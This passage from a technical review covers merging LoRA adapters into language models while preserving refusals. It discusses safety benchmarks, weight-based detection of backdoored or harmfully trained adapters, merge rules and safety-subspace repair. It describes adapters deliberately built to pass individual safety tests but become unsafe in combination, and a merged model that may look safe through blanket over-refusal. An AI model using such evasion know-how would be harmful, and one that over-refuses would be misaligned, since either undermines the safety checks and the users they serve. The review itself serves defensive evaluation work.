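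Single-adapter scores also help explain the merged model's loss of accuracy. Tested alone on GSM8K, the mathematics adapter lost 4.7 points, the general-language adapter 5.3 and the coding adapter 2.2, while the medical adapter gained 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, close to the 9.2 or 10.5 measured after merging. Accuracy changes need not add up this way, but the adapters' separate effects seem enough to explain the GSM8K loss without interference between them.

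A good score after merging doesn't prove that a particular adapter contributed to it either. Liu and colleagues tested their public adapters on 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task to adjust each adapter's strength. Some adapters improved on the base model by more than 5% in relative terms, but few did meaningfully better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. When they merged public adapters with the new one, replacing the public adapters with ones that had random weights gave similar results.

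### The adapter's own safety and bias scores

A task score doesn't measure refusals, and an adapter's label may misdescribe its effect on them. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) reports attaching a safety adapter on its own to each of several small models. The adapter's training data pushed the most strongly aligned model towards compliance. A safety adapter therefore needs testing on the exact model it is meant to protect.

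The base model also needs a score, because an adapter can't remove much refusal from a model that hardly refuses. A small drop in such a model's refusal rate is weak evidence that the adapter is harmless elsewhere. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) excludes Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the model used in the audit's replication, because it refused only 16 to 18% of the harmful requests in a standard list before any fine-tuning.

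The software that grades the responses can also give misleading results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Some of the models learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. With the adapter that scored best on the science questions, Qwen3-8B's measured rate of unsafe responses rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, and these errors may account for part of the increase.

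Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, often because the text is gibberish. Measuring it is especially useful before a merge. If an adapter makes the model answer only in single letters, combining it with others might restore full sentences and expose a loss of refusal that the single-letter answers had hidden.

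Measuring refusals and unsafe responses separately also helps. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the two measures disagreed on about a tenth of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. In most of those cases the model had not explicitly refused, but Llama Guard rated the response safe.

The choice of test can change whether an adapter appears to make a model safer or less safe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it gave fewer unsafe responses than the base model to one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, but more to another, BeaverTails-Intent. An adapter that passes on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another.

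Chance also affects safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. After four passes through one dataset, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. An adapter retrained with the same data and settings therefore needs a new safety test. Scores also varied when they tested the same model repeatedly with randomly sampled responses, so a single test may make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

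Bias scores need large samples. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* uses only the first 100 BBQ questions for each model, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and it treats the results as rough indications. The margin on the bias score for disambiguated questions is about twice as wide because the formula doubles the share of biased answers. It is roughly ±0.20 with 100 answers other than "unknown" and about ±0.04 with 2,500. A small sample can show that an adapter makes bias much worse, but it will miss a modest change.

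### Judging an adapter from its weights

Running safety tests on every adapter in a large public collection would be slow, so some researchers have tried to recognise harmful adapters from their weights. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Paul trained ten healthy ones on responses that people had preferred, and another 14 with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses, but with the preferences reversed. Eight of these 14 were trained to prefer harmful responses and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Ten more were calculated from the model's activations without training, and the last four came from an earlier trial.

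Paul calculated the singular values of each update and compared its main directions with the average for healthy adapters. A simple classifier trained on 23 adapters correctly labelled 11 others as healthy or altered. It gave every altered adapter a higher score than every healthy one (an AUC of 1.00).

To see whether the scores predicted behaviour, Paul gave the models 330 harmful instructions. The attack success rate averaged 11.2% for the healthy adapters, 26.6% for those trained to prefer harmful responses and 15.3% for those trained to prefer unhelpful ones. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and the attack success rate was 0.72.

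The correlation mostly reflects a difference between two groups, because the healthy adapters scored close to 0 and the DPO adapters close to 1. All the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning, so a classifier that detected only the training method could have separated the groups equally well. Harmless adapters trained with DPO would be a useful control. Training method cannot explain why the classifier also distinguished the two kinds of DPO adapter perfectly, but that test set contained only five adapters.

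A classifier trained on DPO adapters did not transfer to the adapters made by formula. It rated every formula-made adapter healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. The formula-made adapters caused the model to produce gibberish, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with working adapters made in a different way. For now, the classifier can help decide which adapters to test first, but a low score does not justify skipping the safety test.

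Weight checks might be more useful for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary safety tests are likely to miss them. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used 20 measurements per adapter to separate 50 backdoored adapters from 50 clean ones perfectly on each of three models. But each model needed its own detector, trained on 500 labelled adapters, and the test didn't cover attackers who try to evade detection.

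*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tested a less specialised method, in which a language model read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes. It flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When it read a comparison of the adapted model's outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48, and only 1 of 48 clean adapters. Part of the weight summary covered layers that these adapters leave unchanged, so a better summary might improve the result.

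### Forecasting conflicts between adapters

Some conflicts may be predictable before merging. Tang and colleagues propose MergeProbe, a tool for forecasting them after the first 10% of an adapter's training. It uses the partly trained adapter and 256 examples of its task to calculate about 200 numbers that measure the kinds of interference described earlier, such as conflicting updates and shifted activations. It also compares gradients, which show how training on each task would change the weights next.

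From these numbers it predicts a mergeability score for each pair:

M = √(G₁G₂) × (R₁ + R₂) ÷ 2

G₁ and G₂ are the adapters' gains over the base model on their own tasks, scaled by a reference gain for each task, and R₁ and R₂ are their retentions after merging. A pair counts as safe if M is at least 0.6 and neither adapter loses more than 15% of its gain. The second condition matters because M contains an average, so it can be high even when one adapter loses much of its gain. For example, with gains of 0.9 and 0.8 and retentions of 0.95 and 0.60, M is about 0.66, but the second adapter has lost 40% of its gain.

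MergeProbe then recommends merging the whole set of adapters directly if the lowest predicted retention is at least 0.85. If the conflict is mild, it recommends adjusting the coefficients. If the conflict lies in a few layers, it recommends removing the conflicting parts. Otherwise, it recommends keeping some adapters separate and switching between them at run time.

Tang and colleagues report that MergeProbe retains an average of 91.4% across five kinds of adapter, compared with 70.5% for direct averaging. For safety, retention is 88.7% compared with 58.3%. However, these figures come from a simulator and a pilot, and Tang and colleagues present them as an illustration of the expected ranking. They built the simulator so that early signals become more informative as training proceeds, so it can't show that this happens with real adapters. MergeProbe also left an average of 2.4 adapters out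 of the merge. When it had to merge all of them, average retention fell to 80.3%, lower than three of the comparison methods.

Measurements on real models suggest that merging success can be predicted, but imprecisely. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) predicts how well pairs of image models will merge from 28 measurements of each pair. Across five merge methods and two model designs, the correlation between predicted and actual success ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so the predictions explained between a fifth and a half of the variation. Gradient measurements were the most consistent predictors, which fits Tang and colleagues' proposal. It is unknown whether the result holds for refusals in language models.

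It is also unclear how far mergeability is a property of a single adapter. Rahamim and colleagues found that updates which merge well tend to keep their skill whatever they are merged with, whereas *Demystifying Mergeability* treats success as a property of the pair. The two views are compatible, because an adapter can keep its own skill in every merge and still impair some of the adapters it is merged with.

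No check on a single adapter can establish that a combination is safe. Small losses of refusal can add up across adapters, and people can deliberately build adapters that pass every test individually but are unsafe when combined. Checking pairs helps, but three adapters can conflict even when every pair looks safe. Ten adapters can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each combination can be merged with different coefficients. Testing all of them is rarely practical, so developers have to rerun the safety tests on the exact combination they will deploy, with its final coefficients.

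## Choosing a merge rule and its weights

A merge rule is a formula that combines several updates into one, and developers control it mainly through the merge coefficients. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) points out that researchers designed the common rules to retain task skills and keep interference low, not to preserve alignment. A merged model can therefore score well on mathematics even if the rule discarded much of what a safety adapter changed.

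### Four common rules

A task adapter might change three weights by (0.8, −0.1, 0.5), while a safety adapter changes the same weights by (−0.6, 0.4, 0.1).

The plain sum adds every update to the base weights at full strength:

θ = θ_base + τ₁ + τ₂ + …

In the example, the merged update is (0.2, 0.3, 0.6). Task arithmetic multiplies this sum by a coefficient λ, so λ = 0.5 gives (0.1, 0.15, 0.3). A developer can also give each adapter its own coefficient.

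TIES has three steps:

1. Trim each update by keeping its largest changes, whether positive or negative, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the trimmed changes and note the sign of the total.
3. Average the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros and changes with the opposite sign. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base weights.

If TIES keeps the two largest changes in each update, the trimmed updates are (0.8, 0, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.4, 0). The total for the first weight is 0.2, which is positive, so TIES drops the −0.6. That leaves one change per weight, and with λ = 1 the merged update is (0.8, 0.4, 0.5).

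TIES has discarded the safety adapter's largest change, which leaves the first weight 1.4 away from its value under the safety adapter alone, compared with 0.8 under the plain sum.

A larger coefficient for the safety adapter may not fix this. The formula in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) applies the coefficients after choosing the signs, so no coefficient can restore the −0.6. In software that applies them beforehand, a safety coefficient above 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33, would keep the −0.6 and drop the task adapter's 0.8. The paper's formula also divides by the number of adapters in the merge, not the number that agree, which would give (0.4, 0.2, 0.25). Because of such differences, two programs that both offer "TIES" can produce different models from the same adapters.

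DARE deletes each entry of each update at random with probability p, divides the surviving entries by 1 − p, and then adds the updates together. With p = 0.5, the safety update might become (−1.2, 0, 0.2) or (0, 0.8, 0). Averaged over many random draws, each entry keeps its original value, so the combined update equals the plain sum. Any single draw is noisy, and at p = 0.5 the standard deviation of each entry is as large as the entry's original magnitude. Much of this noise cancels out across a large matrix, but DARE merges with different random seeds are still different models, so each needs its own safety test.

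### Merging the full products

With LoRA, these rules should act on the product BA, including its scaling factor, and not on B and A separately. For example, if one adapter has B = 2 and A = 1, and another has B = 1 and A = 3, their products are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. Averaging B and A first gives B = 1.5 and A = 2, whose product is 3. This is higher because the product of the averages includes cross terms, which multiply one adapter's B by the other's A.

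Even with the right arithmetic, rules designed for fully fine-tuned models often work less well on LoRA adapters. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) attributes this partly to the rules not accounting for LoRA's two-factor structure.

Rounding can also change the result, even when merging a single adapter. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 adapted models, with weights stored in bf16, a 16-bit number format. A merged model passed if it gave the same answer as the unmerged one on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and if three headline rates differed by no more than two percentage points. Only 3 of the 51 passed. One training method's adapters became less effective after merging, possibly because rounding erased many of their small changes. Near a weight of 0.1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about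 0.0005 apart, so a change of 0.0002 is rounded away.

Halving an adapter's coefficient halves its changes to the weights and makes such losses more likely. Comparing a safety adapter's refusals before and after merging it alone is therefore worthwhile, because the other adapters cannot have caused a loss at that stage.

### Task skill under five rules

*Audit Before You Merge* compared five rules on the four public Llama adapters that had passed its checks. The fifth rule, MagMax, keeps only the largest change that any adapter makes to each weight. TIES and DARE kept half of each update's entries. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

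| Rule | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge (base model) | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Plain sum | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MagMax | 68.5 | 52.4 | 16.8 |

On GSM8K, task arithmetic and TIES scored within one standard error (1.3 points) of the base model. On HumanEval, every rule lost accuracy, from 6.7 points for task arithmetic to 18.3 for the plain sum. HumanEval's standard error is almost four points, so the small gap between task arithmetic and TIES is weak evidence that either is better. None of the tests measured refusal, and none of the four adapters was a safety adapter.

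The GSM8K scores mostly reflect how little each rule changes the model. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K on its own, and a coefficient of zero, which leaves the base model unchanged, would have scored 70.7% and beaten most of the rules. DARE scores close to the plain sum, as expected, because the two rules make the same change on average. Task arithmetic halves that change, and TIES in its usual form also shrinks it by averaging. A fairer comparison would scale every merged update to the same length before testing.

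Smaller changes can also make a model worse at some tasks. When Aharon and colleagues lowered the task arithmetic coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3, the model's HumanEval score rose to 59.8% but its GSM8K score fell to 67.5%.

The Mistral replication gives a better idea of what happens to a useful adapter. The mathematics adapter alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 49.8% to 52.7%, while the general-language adapter alone lowered it to 36.5%. Merging the two gave 49.2% with task arithmetic, 46.5% with TIES, 44.7% with the plain sum and 41.9% with DARE. Even task arithmetic, which scored highest, kept none of the mathematics adapter's gain, with a retention of (49.2 − 49.8) ÷ (52.7 − 49.8), or about −0.2.

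Hitit and colleagues also found that task arithmetic worked best, in a much larger study. They merged 12 publicly shared fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, in groups of 2 to 12, and ran 16 standard benchmarks. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their base model. Task arithmetic beat the base model in 49% of merges of two versions and in every merge of six or more, although the average gain was only about 1% even with all twelve. TIES gained less than 0.2%. Two newer rules that rebuild the merged update from its main directions, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, did worse as the number of versions grew, losing 2.4% and 5.4% with all twelve.

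The two studies agree partly because they use the same name for different rules. Hitit and colleagues set all their coefficients to 1, which by their formula makes task arithmetic the plain sum, the worst rule on GSM8K in the audit. The plain sum may have done better in their study because of the tests. In most of their benchmarks, a model chooses among given answers, whereas in GSM8K and HumanEval it must write out a solution, where one mistake can ruin the answer. The updates may also have differed in size, or the merging software may have rescaled the coefficients. Writing refusals is more like writing solutions than choosing from a list, so the audit's evidence against full-strength sums is more relevant here, although Hitit and colleagues did not measure refusal either.

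### Refusal under the same rules

In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) trained four LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B, for language understanding, mathematics, coding and safety, and merged them with equal coefficients. They measured safety as the percentage of requests the model refused in HEx-PHI, the collection of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments.

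| Merge of four LoRA adapters | Harmful requests refused | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 91.6 | 64.4 | 34.7 |
| Weighted sum of full products | 84.4 | 57.8 | 13.0 |
| Factors combined separately | 79.4 | 54.1 | 14.2 |
| TIES | 77.8 | 24.0 | 32.5 |
| DARE | 74.1 | 48.9 | 34.1 |

The weighted sum of full products kept the most refusals and the least coding ability. DARE did the reverse, so a developer who chose a rule by its coding score would have picked the one that lost the most refusals. With 330 requests, the standard error is about two points, so the ten-point gap between the weighted sum and DARE is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between TIES and the separately combined factors could be. The table may not be a fair test of TIES and DARE, because Zhang and colleagues applied them to the A and B matrices separately rather than to their product.

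Results from fully fine-tuned models avoid that problem. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged safety-trained chat models with mathematics and coding models from the Llama and Mistral families. They first searched for good settings for each rule. On HarmBench, a test made of harmful requests, task arithmetic had a lower attack success rate than TIES in six of seven merges and the same rate in the seventh. For the Llama-3 chat and mathematics models, the rate was 26.5% with task arithmetic and 35.75% with TIES.

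In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, by contrast, TIES kept refusal and nearly eliminated harm grading, but the refusal update was much longer than the harm-grading update. Because TIES trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts by total size, it tends to favour the adapter that made larger changes. That would explain both sets of results, although neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues reported the update lengths needed to confirm it.

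A weighted sum of the adapters' full products, with the safety adapter's coefficient set separately, is the better starting point for merging a safety adapter with stronger task adapters. TIES is riskier when the safety update has a smaller norm than the task updates.

### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

LED-Merging selects weights in three steps, trying to choose them by their importance rather than by how much they changed. Ma and colleagues use "neuron" for what is in effect a single weight.

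The first step, location, estimates how much each weight matters to a task. It multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss on examples of that task, takes the absolute value and averages over the examples. It scores the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the checkpoint all the models started from, and marks the highest-scoring weights in each, up to a chosen fraction. The second step, election, keeps only the weights marked in both. The third, disjoint merging, removes any weight elected for more than one task. The method then adds the remaining weight changes, each multiplied by its adapter's or model's coefficient.

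A weight that matters to both safety and mathematics therefore gets neither adapter's change. If the task adapter in the earlier example elected its first and third weights and the safety adapter its first and second, the merged update would be (0, 0.4, 0.5). The safety adapter's −0.6 is still lost, but the task adapter no longer changes that weight in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues' experiments started from an unaligned checkpoint, so each contested weight went back to its value before safety training.

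Their Mistral results, in percent, show what each part of the method contributes.

| Model | HarmBench attack success | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 54.75 | 50.19 |
| Mathematics model alone | 46.00 | 75.36 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.75 | 60.88 |
| TIES | 62.00 | 59.21 |
| LED-Merging without the third step | 63.00 | 72.93 |
| LED-Merging | 16.00 | 50.34 |

Removing the contested weights cut the attack success rate from 63% to 16%, but it also eliminated most of the mathematics model's gain over the chat model. The merged model kept less than 1% of that gain on GSM8K and about a quarter on MATH, a harder test.

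Oddly, the merged model was much safer than either of its parents. Ma and colleagues warn that a merge can look safe because it no longer follows instructions. They did not count this merge among those failures, and its GSM8K score suggests that it still worked. But they reported no over-refusal rate, so the model may have become safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

On Llama-3, the chat model solved 81.1% of GSM8K and the mathematics model 79.0%, but no merge of the two reached 60%. LED-Merging solved 49.9%, with an attack success rate of 21.0% on HarmBench. The chat model alone was better at mathematics and almost as safe, with an attack success rate of 21.5%. LED-Merging looked more useful for coding. Its merge of the chat and coding models solved 47.2% of MBPP, a set of programming problems, compared with 33.6% for the coding model alone, and had an attack success rate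 of 14.75%.

### Training adapters to stay out of each other's way

LoRI and OSRM are methods applied during training, before merging, so they suit developers who train their own adapters but don't help with downloaded ones.

LoRI fills each adapter's A matrix with random numbers and trains only B. Two small sets of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly orthogonal, so the finished updates are nearly orthogonal too. A sparse version trains only the 10% of entries in B that changed most in a trial run.

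When Zhang and colleagues merged four LoRI adapters as a weighted sum, the model refused 86.6% of harmful requests, compared with 84.4% for ordinary LoRA. That difference is about the size of the standard error, so it is weak evidence for better safety. The coding gain was much clearer, with LoRI scoring 40.5% on HumanEval and ordinary LoRA 13.0%. The sparse version of LoRI refused 84.7% of harmful requests, about the same as ordinary LoRA. Even the best merge fell short of the 92.8% that the LoRI safety adapter achieved alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that merging may not be enough where safety requirements are strict.

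Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, start from the fact that even orthogonal updates can interfere if one adapter responds to the other task's inputs. If h₁ is an activation produced by an input from task 1, a layer merged from two adapters computes

(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The last term is the second adapter's unwanted effect on the first task. It disappears if A₂h₁ = 0, so OSRM chooses A₂ to make this product as small as possible over a sample of task 1's activations. The rows of A₂ must be orthogonal and of length 1, since otherwise the best answer would be a matrix of zeros. The best rows are the directions in which task 1's activations vary least. These are the eigenvectors of S = HᵀH ÷ (k − 1) with the smallest eigenvalues, where the rows of H are the k sampled activations.

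Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (3, 0.1). A task adapter whose matrix A projects onto the first direction gives a response of 3. If A projects onto the second direction instead, the response is 0.1, so the disturbance is thirty times smaller.

Keeping A₂ fixed throughout training hurt accuracy, so Zhang and Zhou used the solution only as a starting point and let training adjust it. Training changed the matrix by at most about 14%. On eight language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-large, an older model, OSRM raised average scores from 70.0 to 76.6 under task arithmetic and from 61.3 to 66.7 under TIES. The adapters' average score before merging hardly changed. Under a rule called RegMean, the average rose by two points, but one task fell from 87.4% to 72.0%.

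Zhang and Zhou did not test refusals, but a developer could do so by collecting activations from harmful requests, then training each task adapter to start in directions where those activations are small. The hard cases would be harmful requests that resemble the task, such as a request for malicious code sent to a coding assistant. Their activations share features with those of ordinary coding requests, so an adapter that ignored them completely probably could not learn to code.

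### Adding adapters one after another

Adapters often arrive over months, and each new one can be merged into the last merged model. With a weighted sum and fixed coefficients, the order of merging makes no difference apart from rounding, but with TIES it can reverse the sign of a weight change. If three adapters change one weight by 0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, merging them together gives a negative total, so TIES averages the two negative changes to get −0.35. Merging the first two gives 0.5, and merging that with the third gives 0.5 again, even though two of the three adapters decrease the weight. Keeping the original adapters and redoing the whole merge from the base model avoids this reversal.

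Some developers can't store every adapter, or want each new one to build on earlier training. Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, propose a method for this case called SLAO, which keeps a single merged adapter however many tasks arrive. Training on each new task starts from the previous task's B and from an A with the same directions as the previous one, made orthogonal. After training on the i-th task, SLAO replaces the merged A with the new A and moves the merged B part of the way towards the new B:

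B_merged ← B_merged + (B_new − B_merged) ÷ √i

The formula gives recent tasks more weight. After four tasks, the first task's B has a direct share of (1 − 1/√2)(1 − 1/√3)(1 − 1/√4), or about 6%, while the fourth task's has 50%. If the first adapter was the safety adapter, refusal would survive mainly because the later adapters started from that adapter, and only to the extent that their training left refusal intact.

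SLAO depends heavily on that inherited starting point. On Llama-2-7B-chat, it averaged 80.4% on a standard set of text-classification tasks, close to the 80.9% from training on all the tasks together, but only 65.7% when each adapter started from scratch. It is therefore a poor choice for merging adapters that different people trained independently. On a more varied set of language tasks, SLAO scored 37.2, well below the 45.2 from joint training. Qiao and Mahdavi did not measure refusals, although the chat model they used had been trained to refuse.

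Zhang and colleagues trained a safety adapter first, then continued training a separate copy of it on each task. Ordinary LoRA adapters lost much of their refusal behaviour, most severely after training on about 170,000 language-understanding examples. Sparse LoRI preserved refusal best because each task could change only a tenth of the entries in B. Any two tasks had about 1% of B's entries in common, as expected if each task's tenth were chosen independently. Because this approach gives every task its own safety-trained adapter, it suits switching between adapters better than merging them.

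*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) proposes MaLoRA, a rule for setting the coefficients of separately trained adapters. It is based on the margin, the amount by which a classifier's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. Each adapter's coefficient is the base model's average margin on its original data divided by the adapted model's average margin on the new task. MaLoRA then multiplies all the coefficients by a single number tuned on validation data.

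An adapter with a small margin gets a large coefficient. In the simplified linear model behind the method, if the base model's margin is 2, a task adapter's is 4 and a safety adapter's is 1, the coefficients are 0.5 and 2, and every margin after merging is 2. Xu and colleagues prove that this choice maximises the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights, provided that examples from different tasks are orthogonal. MaLoRA merges all the adapters at once, but adding another later is easy because its coefficient doesn't depend on the others, and only the overall number needs tuning again. In theory, if all the tasks are equally hard, the margin relative to the size of the weights shrinks as adapters are added, in proportion to 1/√(T + 1), where T is the number of adapters.

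MaLoRA's practical benefit so far is small. Across six image and text classification benchmarks, models merged with MaLoRA kept on average 93.3% of the separate adapters' accuracy, compared with 93.2% for task arithmetic and 93.0% for TIES. Simple averaging did slightly better than MaLoRA on CivilComments, a test of recognising toxic comments and the closest of the six to a safety task.

MaLoRA is awkward for safety adapters for two reasons. A written answer has no fixed list of classes, so users would first have to define a margin for refusal, perhaps by comparing the probabilities of a refusing and a complying first sentence. The method also gives a coefficient of zero to any adapter whose average margin is zero or negative, which would exclude a safety adapter with such a margin from the merge.

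### Setting the coefficients when safety comes first

MaLoRA's theory treats every task as equally important, and many coefficient searches maximise an average score. For a safeguard, it is better to set a minimum standard and then choose the coefficients λ that solve

maximise task score(λ), subject to attack success rate(λ) ≤ a and over-refusal rate(λ) ≤ o

The developer fixes the limits a and o before the search. If the base model already refuses well, its rates are a natural choice, since the merge should not make it less safe.

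In Ma and colleagues' Mistral results, the best merge depends on the objective. The last column is the average of the GSM8K score and 100 minus the attack success rate.

| LED-Merging setting | Attack success | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few weights kept from the chat model | 7.75 | 42.38 | 67.3 |
| Adjusted coefficients | 11.00 | 49.66 | 69.3 |
| Main setting | 16.00 | 50.34 | 67.2 |
| No removal of contested weights | 63.00 | 72.93 | 55.0 |

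Choosing by the average always selects the adjusted coefficients. With a 10% limit on the attack success rate, only the first setting is acceptable, and with a 20% limit the main setting is best. However, none of the settings that pass the 20% limit scores noticeably higher on GSM8K than the unmerged chat model (50.19%), which the search alone would not show.

The search should start with the task coefficients at zero. If the base model with only the safety adapter misses the limits, adjusting the task adapters is unlikely to help. The safety adapter should have its own coefficient, because a shared value of 0.5 halves its effect as well as the task adapters'. Trying five values for every coefficient in a merge of one safety adapter and four task adapters would take 5⁵ = 3,125 merges. Giving the four task adapters a common coefficient reduces that to 25, and the developer can then adjust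 them individually around the best result.

Testing the whole grid is safer than raising the task coefficient until the model fails, because scores do not always move in one direction as the coefficient rises. In the audit, task arithmetic scored lower on GSM8K at a coefficient of 0.3 than at 0 or 0.5. For the same reason, a setting whose neighbours on the grid also pass is a better choice than one surrounded by failures.

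A merge near the limit can pass by chance. With 300 harmful requests and a limit of 5%, a merge with 15 successful attacks would just pass, but its true rate could easily be higher. To be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the developer should accept no more than 8 successful attacks. Picking the best of 25 merges also favours lucky results, so the chosen merge needs a final test on requests not used in the search.

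The range of allowed coefficients also needs a limit. Aharon and colleagues ran a search that chose among −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for each adapter, scoring each merge on 200 GSM8K training problems. The search chose −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, which meant subtracting the adapter intended to help with the task. The resulting model scored 67.2% on the full GSM8K test, better than the plain sum but worse than task arithmetic or TIES. The exact coefficient deserves little trust because, according to the paper, the winning combination appears three times in the search results, with scores of 49%, 47% and 34%. Still, a search that scores only task skill could likewise subtract a safety adapter or set its coefficient to zero.

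*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* recommends treating safety as protected and having a person make the deployment decision, and it warns against silently dropping a safety adapter because its predicted mergeability score is low. If no combination of coefficients meets the limits and still improves the task, the task adapter is the one to leave out. It can instead be kept separate and switched on only for requests that need it, provided the model also passes the safety tests while that adapter is active.

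## Removing the part of an adapter that weakens refusal

A developer can try to remove only the part of a task adapter that weakens refusal before leaving the whole adapter out of a merge. This requires estimating the safety subspace, the set of directions in weight space that carry refusal behaviour, which developers can do by comparing two versions of the same model. Some repair methods then keep the part of the adapter inside the subspace, while others keep the part outside it.

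### Estimating the subspace

The estimate starts from an aligned model, which refuses harmful requests, and an unaligned checkpoint of the same model. For each weight matrix, the difference is

D = W_aligned − W_unaligned

A singular value decomposition splits D into directions and ranks them by how much of the difference each one accounts for. The first k output directions span the safety subspace. If they form the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ is the projection onto the subspace, and an adapter's update splits exactly into a part inside and a part outside:

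ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The overlap score is the share of the update's squared length that lies inside:

overlap = ‖PΔW‖² ÷ ‖ΔW‖²

Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety direction is (1, 0) and the update is (0.3, 0.4). The part of the update along the safety direction is (0.3, 0). Its squared length is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the whole update, so the overlap is 36%. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4).

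The overlap score does not depend on the sign of a weight change. The update (−0.3, 0.4) also scores 36%, even though it moves the first weight away from the aligned model while (0.3, 0.4) moves it closer. Removing everything inside the subspace would therefore also delete the useful part of a safety adapter, so a developer should apply this removal only to task adapters.

With eight directions and a matrix of 4096 rows, a random update has an expected overlap score of 8 ÷ 4096, or about 0.002.

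The choice of unaligned checkpoint determines what the subspace contains. Many developers of open models publish a pretrained version, from before the model learned to follow instructions. The difference between this version and the finished model includes everything the later training taught, such as how to hold a conversation. The difference is much narrower when the unaligned checkpoint is a copy of the finished model that has lost only its refusals.

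### Keeping the part inside the subspace

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, used the broad difference, between the pretrained and finished models. Their exact projection is D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ, which uses every direction in D. This has a drawback, because if D is square and has full rank, the formula gives the identity matrix and changes nothing. They also proposed a faster version,

C = DDᵀ ÷ ‖D‖

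which took 0.0086 seconds to calculate instead of 2.17. It isn't a true projection, because it multiplies the update's component along each direction by σ² ÷ ‖D‖, where σ is that direction's singular value. It therefore favours the directions that alignment changed most, and it can also change the update's overall size.

For each layer, Safe LoRA calculates the cosine similarity between the original update ΔW and the projected update CΔW. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, it replaces the original update with the projected one. Otherwise, it keeps the original. With a true projection, this cosine is the square root of the overlap score. In the two-weight example the cosine is 0.6, so the update would stay unchanged with τ = 0.5 and be replaced with (0.3, 0) with τ = 0.7.

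In the first results, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca from 86.7% to 6.7%. Another adapter was trained to summarise dialogues on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. Projecting about 11% of its layers reduced attack success from 45.5% to 8.8% and lowered summary quality by less than one point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of layers.

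Later tests of Safe LoRA were less favourable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA on four tasks and four models. On the Llama models, Safe LoRA usually reduced both unsafe responses and accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, its most accurate version cut unsafe responses from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Its safest version cut unsafe responses to 2.5% but lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. For Qwen3-4B trained on GSM8K, Safe LoRA improved both measures. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, even the safest version gave more unsafe responses than ordinary LoRA (6.6% against 5.7%) and was about 10 points less accurate. This comparison favoured Safe LoRA, because the researchers chose the Safe LoRA version for its low rate of unsafe responses and the ordinary adapter for its accuracy.

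The threshold also needs tuning for each model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which uses the same cosine test to choose layers to merge with a safer model, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 for Safe LoRA.

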